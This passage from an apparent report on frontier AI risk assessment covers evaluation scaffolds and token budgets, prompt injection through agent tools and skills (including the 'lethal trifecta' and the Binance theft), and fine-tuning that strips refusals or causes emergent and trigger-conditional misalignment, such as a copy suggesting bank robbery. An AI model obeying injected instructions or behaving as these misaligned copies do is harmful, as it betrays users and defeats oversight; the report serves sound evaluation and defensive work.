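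The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's interface, and counting those runs as failures halves it to 14 points. The ReAct scaffold also had different tools (a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor), so the gap could come from the loop, the tools or both. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and Haiku still did clearly worse on the easier questions when it had to plan everything first, getting 22.6% right.

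Results on long software tasks were different. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Many people suspected that METR's general-purpose scaffolds understated time horizons, since Anthropic and OpenAI have put much more work into their own coding products. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared those products with METR's scaffolds and found no significant difference in time horizon. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat the ReAct scaffold for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat METR's own Triframe scaffold for GPT-5 in only 14.5%.

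METR suggests that the commercial products do no better because their makers designed them for people who check in often, while these tests ran with no user present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. The Codex comparison might also have been different with GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model tuned for that product.

The two studies suggest that competent scaffolds can perform alike on one kind of task, while a poor match between model, scaffold and tools can make the model seem much less capable than it is. An evaluator who tests only one scaffold can't tell which case applies. Starace suggests running at least one alternative, which takes little work compared with building a new benchmark.

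### The computing budget

The scaffold also controls when the model stops. Evaluators usually set a limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and count a task as failed if the model reaches the limit before finishing.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised these limits for six models while keeping the scaffold the same. They also let models submit more than one answer. Average gains over the largest budget in common use were as follows:

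| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised to | Gain, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

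The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Testers already use large budgets for software, so the small gains there don't show that budgets are unimportant. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body where most of these researchers work, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the software benchmarks by about 25%.

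Larger token budgets helped more on hacking tests. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 exercises, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. According to AISI, models solved about 8% of the exercises only after using at least 10 million tokens. For the strongest current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon at an 80% success rate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because AISI says elsewhere that the longest task in this suite is 12 hours long.

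A low token limit affects long tasks most, because the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would take. AISI estimates that one simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A fixed limit can also distort estimates of how fast models are improving, since newer models gain more from extra computation. Over the past year, the trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

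Giving a model more compute doesn't always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly hit its token limit on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, yet a much larger budget barely improved its results. Running out of tokens is therefore weak evidence that a model was close to succeeding. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that larger budgets raised scores on Cybench but did not reliably do so on a defensive benchmark, where agents investigate security logs. On that benchmark, agents often used the extra budget to run more searches after they had already missed the key evidence.

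AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. Experiments by McFadyen and colleagues partly support this. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when the scaffold gave models feedback on whether each answer was right, but 9.3 when it didn't. Real attackers often get such feedback just by trying, since a break-in either works or doesn't, while someone designing a weapon may have to wait months for it.

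The useful result for a risk assessment is a curve of success against budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but only for the scaffold and tools tested.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. In 2024 METR published example guidelines for how much effort an evaluator should make before concluding that a model can't do something. Under these guidelines, the model should at least be able to reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its memory. If several scaffolds or versions are available, the evaluator should use whichever performs best.

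The evaluator then reads and sorts the failed attempts. Some failures are "spurious", meaning that an easy fix would remove them on nearly any task. For example, a bug may cut off the instructions, or the model may wrongly believe it has no internet access. The evaluator fixes these failures, even during the final test, or counts the attempt as a success. "Real" failures, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. The evaluator should try to reduce them on a separate set of practice tasks, but must not fix any that remain in the final test. Tradeoffs fall between these two types, because a fix that helps on one task may hurt on another. For example, a model that checks every step carefully may run out of budget.

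At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. METR suggests having another team try later, to check the claim. METR had not yet run a full evaluation with this method and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". The field has since become more formal. For example, AISI's *Science of Evaluations* series added a structured protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025.

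These guidelines are for measuring capability, and following them in a safety test can give the wrong answer. If a scaffold drops part of the question, as Gringras's map-reduce did, a capability tester should repair it, because a determined attacker would. But a safety tester needs to leave the fault in if the product is sold with it, because customers will encounter it. METR counts an ethical refusal as a spurious failure, since a little further training is likely to remove it, but for ordinary users of the product the refusal is a working safeguard. An assessment therefore needs results from both the strongest scaffold an attacker could plausibly build and the scaffolds ordinary users will have.

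### When to test again

Even a thorough test covers only the scaffolds and budgets available at the time. The developer may later add a memory feature, or someone else may publish a better agent framework, and the same model can then do more than it did in the test. Microsoft addresses this by promising to retest at least every six months. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* proposes testing in response to events instead.

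It lists three kinds of trigger. The first is a model exceeding the previous state of the art on general benchmarks, during training or after deployment. The second is a significant change to the system after release, such as a link to new software, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. The third is a significant development outside the company, such as a new agent framework or a new way around safeguards.

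A developer knows when it changes its own product, so the second trigger is fairly easy to apply. The third requires someone to follow what outsiders build and judge whether it matters for a given model. AISI offers the list as a starting point for discussion and doesn't define "significant". A company could reasonably write its own definition, such as a rule that it retests whenever a new scaffold beats the one in its last assessment by 10 points on a public benchmark.

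Repeating every test after every change would be too expensive. AISI has been developing a tiered system that starts with automated tests, which take a few days. A worrying result leads to one or two weeks of closer work, and serious cases get several weeks, with expert testers and sometimes trials with human participants. The first tier is the weak point because quick tests with a poor scaffold or a small budget may find nothing, and then the more thorough tests are never run. AISI treats the reliability of the quick tests as an open question.

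Falling prices are harder to catch with a list of events, because as tokens get cheaper, more people can afford attacks that were once too expensive, even if nobody releases anything new. A developer could prepare by testing well above the budgets attackers can afford today and recording the cost at which a model first completes each dangerous task. AISI is working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, and on "minimum informative budgets", the point at which more computing stops enabling a model to complete new tasks.

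## Tools, connectors and the software an agent depends on

An AI agent acts through tools, which are functions in other software that its scaffold calls at the model's request. Customers choose many of these tools and outside programmers maintain them, often after the model's developer has finished testing. Tools that are harmless separately can leak private data when one agent has them all. In October 2026, hackers used one of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance's own AI tools while stealing about $6.3 billion from the exchange.

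### How an agent reaches other software

The simplest link is a tool definition, a short text with the tool's name, its purpose and the information it needs. For the email agent's refund tool, the definition might be "refunds a payment; needs an order number and an amount". The scaffold puts the definition into the prompt, and the model uses it to decide when to call the tool. Someone who rewrites the definition can therefore change the agent's behaviour without touching the payment software.

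Writing a definition for every service takes work, so many people use ready-made connectors. The best-known standard for these is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024. A program called an MCP server offers a set of tools in a common format, and any compatible agent can connect to it. Whoever runs the server can later add or change tools.

A skill is a package of instructions for a kind of task, written in ordinary language and sometimes including scripts that the agent can run. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found scripts in 44% of the skills on one marketplace, ClawHub, and in 12 to 16% of those from three other sources. *SkillProbe* (2026) reports that agents load skills in three stages and take in only what the current task requires. A tester whose tasks never call for a particular skill may therefore never see how the agent behaves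 with that skill's full instructions loaded.

Skills and connectors often install further code from package registries, which are public collections of software such as npm and PyPI. Many tools also need stored credentials (passwords and access tokens) to get into an account. A credential can allow more than the tool's description mentions. If the email agent's refund tool uses a payment credential that also permits changes to customers' bank details, anyone who takes over the agent could make those changes.

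### Why a list of tools goes out of date

Suppose a developer tests an agent in March with ten tools and records their names. By June, a customer may have installed an eleventh, a connector's operator may have rewritten two of the original ten, and the author of another may have stopped maintaining it. The March list would then no longer accurately describe the agent's tools.

Holzbauer and colleagues measured some of this turnover while collecting 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and the code-hosting site GitHub. One marketplace, ClawHub, stores its skills itself, but the other two, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, mostly link to outside repositories (project folders on sites like GitHub), so whoever controls a repository decides what users download. About 21,800 of the skills listed on those two sites, roughly a fifth of their entries, had disappeared from the repositories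 that were supposed to hold them.

An outsider can also take control of a skill that is already listed in a marketplace. The researchers identified seven abandoned repositories where this could have happened, affecting 121 listed skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations. The outsider could have changed a skill's contents while its name and place in the marketplace stayed the same. An assessment that records the exact version of each tool, rather than only its name, can detect such a change. The agent's operator can then block updates until someone has reviewed them, though this also delays security fixes.

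Figures about the marketplaces quickly become outdated. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March 2026 Cisco report that one campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry, which implies a total of about 4,000 skills. Holzbauer and colleagues counted 18,412 on 9 March, and 800 would be less than 5% of that.

### Text that the model treats as an instruction

Most programs keep commands and data apart, so a mail program can display the sentence "delete this file" without deleting anything. But a language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and the text returned by its tools as one sequence of tokens, and it can't reliably tell which parts it should obey. An attacker who can put text where the agent will read it, such as on a web page or in an email, could direct the agent. This is called prompt injection, a term the programmer Simon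 Willison coined by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

The attacker needs no permissions of their own, because the agent already has them. The email agent needs permission to read customers' files so it can answer questions about orders, and permission to send email so it can reply. If a message from a stranger leads the agent to look up a customer's file and send it out, the agent has used both permissions for a purpose nobody approved, even though each step looks like its normal work.

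*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists the three ingredients of such a leak: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three is vulnerable to this attack. The third is hard to rule out, because even a tool that only loads an image from a web address can send data to whoever runs that address. Email alone can supply all three, so the email agent has had them since it was first switched on.

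Willison lists well over a dozen products in which people had demonstrated the attack between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app for iPhones. The list shows that the weakness is common across vendors, but it gives no rate and doesn't show how often criminals used the attack. The vendors fixed almost all of these cases promptly, usually by closing the route through which stolen data could leave. They can do that for a product they control, but not for a customer who connects a mail tool from one company to a database tool from another, which MCP makes easy. Willison's later collection, *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, continues into the second half of 2026 and still describes the combination as a security hole.

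Some companies sell filters that are meant to catch injected instructions. Willison is suspicious of them and argues that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts got through would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that catches one wording will probably catch similar ones. A model may also ignore an instruction that reaches it. Still, estimating the risk requires the number of attempts as well as the filter's success rate per attempt. Microsoft notes in its guidance on threat modelling for AI systems that behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product with global use.

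### Ten tools and 36 chains

Testing tools one by one misses data leaks that arise only when an agent uses several tools together. Suppose an agent has ten tools. Four read untrusted text, such as web pages and incoming mail, while three hold private data and three can send data out. All ten may pass when tested alone, because the web reader has no private data to leak, the customer database contains no hostile text, and the mail sender has nothing to send.

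A leak needs one tool of each kind, so the number of three-tool chains that could produce one is:

4 × 3 × 3 = 36

An eleventh tool that sends data out adds one single-tool test and 12 chains. Doubling the number of tools of every kind doubles the single-tool tests to 20 but raises the chains to 288.

These 36 chains are candidates to check, and many may be safe. The scaffold might require a person to approve every outgoing message, or one of the "private" sources might hold nothing of value. A single tool can also contain a whole chain. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public posts written by strangers, open private code and publish changes. A test of that tool alone could have found the problem, if the tester had thought to put hostile text in a public post.

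An assessor can use the count without running 36 full tests. They can label each tool with what it reads, holds and sends, then check whether one agent ever has all three kinds at once. If the company removes the three sending tools, the count falls to zero. It also falls to zero for each agent if the company gives the private data to a separate agent, provided the two agents can't pass text to each other. These labels let the threat model describe the leak, which even a complete list of tool names doesn't do.

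Willison's three ingredients are a threat model that covers only data theft. Reading untrusted text and being able to delete files or move money is enough to make an agent dangerous. If two of the three tools that hold private data can also erase it, another 4 × 2 = 8 chains end in lost data without sending anything out. The email agent's double refund can happen without hostile text, because it starts when payment software repeats a request.

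### How many skills are dangerous

Several teams have estimated what share of agent skills is unsafe, and their results range from about 0.5% to almost 50%. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) combined fixed rules with a language model to search skills for security weaknesses. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) looked for weaknesses and malware. Holzbauer and colleagues collected skill marketplaces' own scan results, then checked a set of flagged skills against the projects they came from.

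| Source | What was examined | What was counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub's own scan results | Skills flagged | 46.8% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | 3,984 skills | At least one critical issue | 13.4% |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | The same 3,984 skills | Confirmed malicious payloads | 76, or about 2 per 100 skills |
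| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 flagged pairs of skill and repository | Still suspicious in context | 0.52% |

The studies differ mainly in what they count. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, and an author can create one through carelessness, while malware requires intent. Scanner error seems to explain less of the 26.1% than this difference does. In a check of 200 skills, 86.7% of those that the *Agent Skills in the Wild* classifier flagged were real cases, and it found 82.5% of all the real cases. If those rates held across the whole sample, the corrected share would be 26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825, or about 27%, close to the published figure.

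Holzbauer and colleagues got the lowest figure by checking whether each flagged skill made sense in its project. A skill that opens network connections and handles passwords looks alarming on its own but is unremarkable in a project for managing servers. Only 15 of the 2,887 flagged pairs still looked suspicious once they considered the project's documentation and code. This is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, and that anyone who took the 46.8% at face value would badly overestimate the number of malicious skills.

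This result is weaker evidence that skills are safe. The check covers only flagged skills with a GitHub project to compare against, and ClawHub hosts its own skills, so the 0.52% can't simply replace that marketplace's 46.8%. The researchers call their score an aid for deciding what to examine first, and an attacker could presumably write a convincing project around a malicious skill. Even a small share of malware can matter if many people install it. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* reports that at least eight of the malicious skills it confirmed were still available on ClawHub when it was published.

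Both the scanners and the contextual check also examine one skill at a time. According to *SkillProbe*, ClawHub scans individual packages for known malware, exposed passwords and explicit prompt injection. Three harmless, well-written skills could pass all of these checks and still form one of the 36 chains on a customer's computer. The 0.52% is therefore an estimate for one cause of harm, malicious skills, and an assessor can learn almost nothing from it about combinations of skills.

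### The Binance theft

The Binance theft involved an AI tool that the company had deployed internally. Binance published its findings on 3 November 2026, and *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the fullest account of them.

In June, an engineer on the team responsible for cryptocurrency wallets at the exchange Binance clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what work the engineer and his colleagues did. In September they approached a second engineer through a job-hunting platform, interviewed him for a fake job and got him to download an "assignment" that contained malware.

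On 20 October, the attackers used an internal AI tool from the second engineer's computer to compromise the machines of two more people, one of whom was the wallet engineer from June. His new computer held a token that let him deploy software. On 29 October, the attackers used stolen credentials to run their own program, and within four minutes five internet-connected wallets had sent them 233 million units of the currency XRP. The last unauthorised transfer came almost four hours after the first, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

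Press accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the hack. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, describes a "hijacked AI tool", and the headline blames the hack on employees using AI to write software. But the June engineer was only trying to install an AI coding tool when he downloaded the tampered program, and Binance replaced that computer. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, opens by reporting that the attackers used the internal tool to take control of the wallets. The detailed timeline in the same article supports only a narrower claim, that the tool helped the attackers reach two developers' systems and that they used stolen credentials for the rest of the attack nine days later. Muncaster quotes Binance's own description as "compromised internal AI tooling".

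Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the victim's AI was the only new element in the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps (a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission) and says that "none of it required a model". He also says that few security experts have asked what hackers can do with the AI tools their targets already use, despite years of asking what hackers can do with AI.

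Segal's list also suggests a limit to how much the AI tool mattered. An intruder who controls an employee's computer often has other ways to reach colleagues, and a narrower deployment token might have stopped the theft whatever the AI tool did. The public evidence doesn't show whether the attackers would have failed without the tool, but it was part of the attack path, which is reason enough to include it in a threat model.

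Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October within hours of the theft, described a compromised engineer's laptop and access to a service container, and reported no sign that private keys had leaked. The public account did not include the AI tool until four days later. Counts of AI-related incidents based on early reports will therefore tend to be too low.

### Whose assessment should have included the tool

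The case for the deployer, here Binance, rests first on what it knew about the tool. Binance decided which employees could use the tool and what it could reach, while the company that trained the underlying model may not have known the tool existed. Microsoft advises teams to model a system as it actually operates, including its data sources, the tools it can call and the points where a person must approve an action. It also warns that AI systems often fail in the gaps between components. After the theft, Binance rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which a deployer can do without help from the model's developer.

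The case for the developer starts with the weakness behind prompt injection, which is that a model can confuse text with instructions. Every company that uses the model inherits this weakness, and customers can work around it but can't retrain the model. It would also be wasteful for thousands of customers each to measure it. The developer can foresee that customers will build internal agents with access to employees' computers, even if it doesn't know about Binance's tool in particular. Some developers also encourage people to combine tools, as Anthropic did by creating MCP and the common format for skills.

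Neither Muncaster nor AsiaOne identifies the model or reports how the attackers used the tool. If the attackers planted text that the tool then obeyed, the theft involved prompt injection, a weakness that a developer can measure and reduce. But they may simply have given the tool commands from the second engineer's account. Even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection might have carried out those commands, because they came from an authorised user's account. The failure would then lie in what one employee's account could make the tool do, which only Binance could have assessed.

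In either version, Binance's assessment should have included the tool, because only Binance could list it. The developer's assessment should have covered the general case of an intruder with an employee's login and an internal agent that can reach other machines. A developer could publish how often its model obeyed injected text, with which kinds of tools and after how many attempts. A deployer could then compare those conditions with its own tools, and would have to run its own tests where they differ.

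The new laws in California and New York require neither assessment. The theft did enough damage to meet the threshold for a catastrophe in both laws, but people planned and directed it, so on a plain reading it falls outside their shared definition of catastrophic risk. Binance is also a customer, not a developer covered by the laws. Ordinary cybersecurity rules may cover its internal AI tool like any other software, but a company that relies on those rules has to notice that the tool can take instructions from the text it reads.

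## Fine-tuned and modified copies of a model

Customers can change the model itself as well as the tools around it. Retraining a model on a few thousand examples may produce a copy that refuses less, is more capable in a dangerous subject, or behaves worse on topics that the examples never mention. The developer's tests usually cover only the original. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's model gpt-oss on questions about creating biological threats. The released version scored 0% because it refused to answer, but after retraining it scored above the human experts' baseline.

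### How one model becomes many

The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning. A customer collects example requests with the answers it wants, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until the model gives similar answers. The company with the email agent might fine-tune the model on 5,000 old replies so that the agent writes in the company's style.

To fine-tune a closed model, the customer uploads the examples to the developer's fine-tuning service. The developer trains and hosts the copy, so it can inspect the examples, test the copy and switch it off. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and change them privately. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, distributes its newest model this way on its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and modified copies.

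Retraining all 2.8 trillion of that model's parameters would be expensive. A cheaper method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. If W is a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, the add-on consists of two thin tables, B and A, and the modified model uses W + BA in place of W. At rank 32, a common setting, B and A together hold 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 numbers, about 1.6% of the 16.8 million in W. People can share the add-on as a separate file, which others can attach to their own copies of the original model.

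Merging and distillation make it harder to say what counts as a copy. Merging combines the weights of several modified models, for example by averaging them, with no further training. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which passes on some of the second model's abilities without access to its weights. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, customers would still learn little about Kimi K3's safeguards from Anthropic's assessment of Fable.

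Nobody can count all these copies, because a person who modifies a model on their own computers doesn't have to tell anyone. The public ones include many "uncensored" versions, whose makers have trained them to stop refusing requests. Wallace and colleagues mention several based on DeepSeek's R1, including one from the search company Perplexity.

### Losing the refusals

Removing refusals on purpose is easy with open weights. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on those requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its score on a test of graduate-level science. The original model's refusal rate is therefore almost useless for judging what a determined attacker can get from an open-weight model.

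Customers can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a finding that harmless fine-tuning alone raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in one common type of model. It also reports some degradation in its own experiments after training models on secure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and mildly misaligned after 5 to 10 training steps on ordinary human-written data. The email company could have the same problem after teaching its agent the house style, and would have no obvious reason to look for it.

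### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning sometimes does much more than remove a model's refusals. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes.

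The size of the effect depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training copies on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. One copy, trained only on bad car advice, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice didn't cause the effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, and it is harder for a developer to spot when screening customers' training data. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the answers in the health data were subtly wrong, while for code it took three-quarters.

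Wang and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into individual features, and found a feature that responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training it to give bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, who also behave badly on other subjects.

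Screening the data for harmful content may also fail because data that looks harmless can pass on traits of the model that generated it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on insecure code wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers deleted every sequence containing a number with negative associations, such as 666 or 911. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

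### How common is it?

Later experiments have given conflicting results on how often narrow training has this effect. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They repeated the training with a different random seed and counted only the difference between the insecure-code and secure-code versions. Two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned both times, and three did so once. The effect also reappeared in GPT-4o.

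Schreiber and Goldstein argue that the misalignment comes from training for too long. Models learned to write insecure code early and usually became misaligned later. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping at an earlier saved version kept at least 90% of the coding skill, with no statistically significant misalignment. Stopping early is useful for someone who saves intermediate versions and tests each one for misalignment. A customer who never tests won't know when to stop, and Schreiber and Goldstein could not get intermediate versions of GPT-4o. A small real effect could also fail to reach statistical significance in a sample of 720 answers per model.

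Training data matters as well as size, because other datasets can misalign smaller models. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. But in *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six small models trained on risky or bad advice mixed with ordinary chat showed a significant effect, at 18%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the results were highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and suggests that they may partly be artefacts of the datasets and tests.

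*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) is harder to reconcile with that view. Alignment scores fell in all four of the large model families it tested after the models were trained on insecure code. Two were modified through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and two with LoRA add-ons. Even where the effect is real, a single rate of misbehavior describes it poorly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 13 training sets and found that copies with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

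Most narrow fine-tuning probably doesn't produce a broadly malicious model, but nobody can yet reliably predict which training sets will. A developer can't find out by testing one copy.

### Copies that pass the usual questions

Misaligned copies at first seemed easy to repair. Wang and colleagues trained the GPT-4o copy that had learned from insecure code on secure code instead, for 35 steps of four examples each. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%.

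In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of repair with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The repaired models could pass the usual tests and still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original training data. One such prompt only asked the model to format its answer as a Python string.

Mixing harmless chat into the training data from the start had a similar result. This table gives the share of misaligned answers:

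| Model | Usual questions, with up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The trigger can also be a topic unrelated to code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the 20% that used fish also included a poisonous ingredient. The copy gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. It scored as well as the original on a standard test of truthfulness, so that test would not have caught the problem either.

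In a threat model, the form of the question is a fixed variable. An assessor who has only the finished copy would have to guess which prompts to try, but the person who trained it can use the training examples to write similar test questions. Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small-scale and artificial, and they found that harmless data often lowers the misalignment rate even when the trigger is present. Adding harmless data may therefore be worthwhile, but finding no misalignment on the usual questions is weak evidence that it has worked.

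### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to include hostile modification in its risk assessment. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could retrain an existing model but not build a similar one from scratch. They then acted as that attacker and retrained a nearly finished version of the larger gpt-oss model using OpenAI's own training methods.

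For biology, they trained the model to answer dangerous questions and search the web. The training data included public and internal datasets, and laboratory protocols in which the model had to find errors that another model had inserted. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its "High" danger threshold in both areas. In biology, they also compared them with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

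The biology training raised the model's scores a lot, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It scored about the same as o3 on tests by the non-profit SecureBio. It generally did better than the other open-weight models, but only by small margins.

Training raised gpt-oss's score on professional-level hacking challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and no model succeeded in simulated networks without hints. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already do with other open-weight models, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

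The paper acknowledges several reasons a real attacker might do better. The training sets were small, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffolds were basic and couldn't delegate work to sub-agents. The researchers didn't put back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests were harmless proxies for individual steps in an attack. OpenAI also skipped the third risk its framework tracks, AI that improves itself, because it thought a little extra training was unlikely to change the result.

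However, OpenAI did not retrain the competing open-weight models, so it underestimated what attackers could already do with them and may have overstated how much gpt-oss added.

The hacking result is less certain than the biology result. A larger token budget might have raised the score, as it did in McFadyen and colleagues' hacking tests, and a better scaffold might have helped with the failures that OpenAI saw. Still, the study varied something that a test of the released model would have held fixed, and in biology this completely changed the result.

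Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would find the method useful, but there is little public evidence that many have adopted it. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 had a published safety result specific to that model, and nine had one by launch. Even those 31 models may not have been tested for hostile retraining. The review covers no Western developers and includes many models older than OpenAI's study, and companies may run tests that they don't publish.

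### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can try to limit what a model can reveal if attackers remove its refusals. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related data from the training text and practice environments but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

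Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives results from the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open-weight model) | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its gain over K3. Its score rose by 47.7 points, compared with the 57.2 it would have gained without the cuts. They probably removed so little because finding and exploiting a flaw draws heavily on ordinary programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

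The experiment is also a limited test of the method. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so the filtering came too late to affect what K3 had already learned. Filtering the text from the start might work better, because the model would have less hidden knowledge for an attacker to bring out.

OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets in the original training of gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing it, so this result doesn't rule out that stricter filtering could work.

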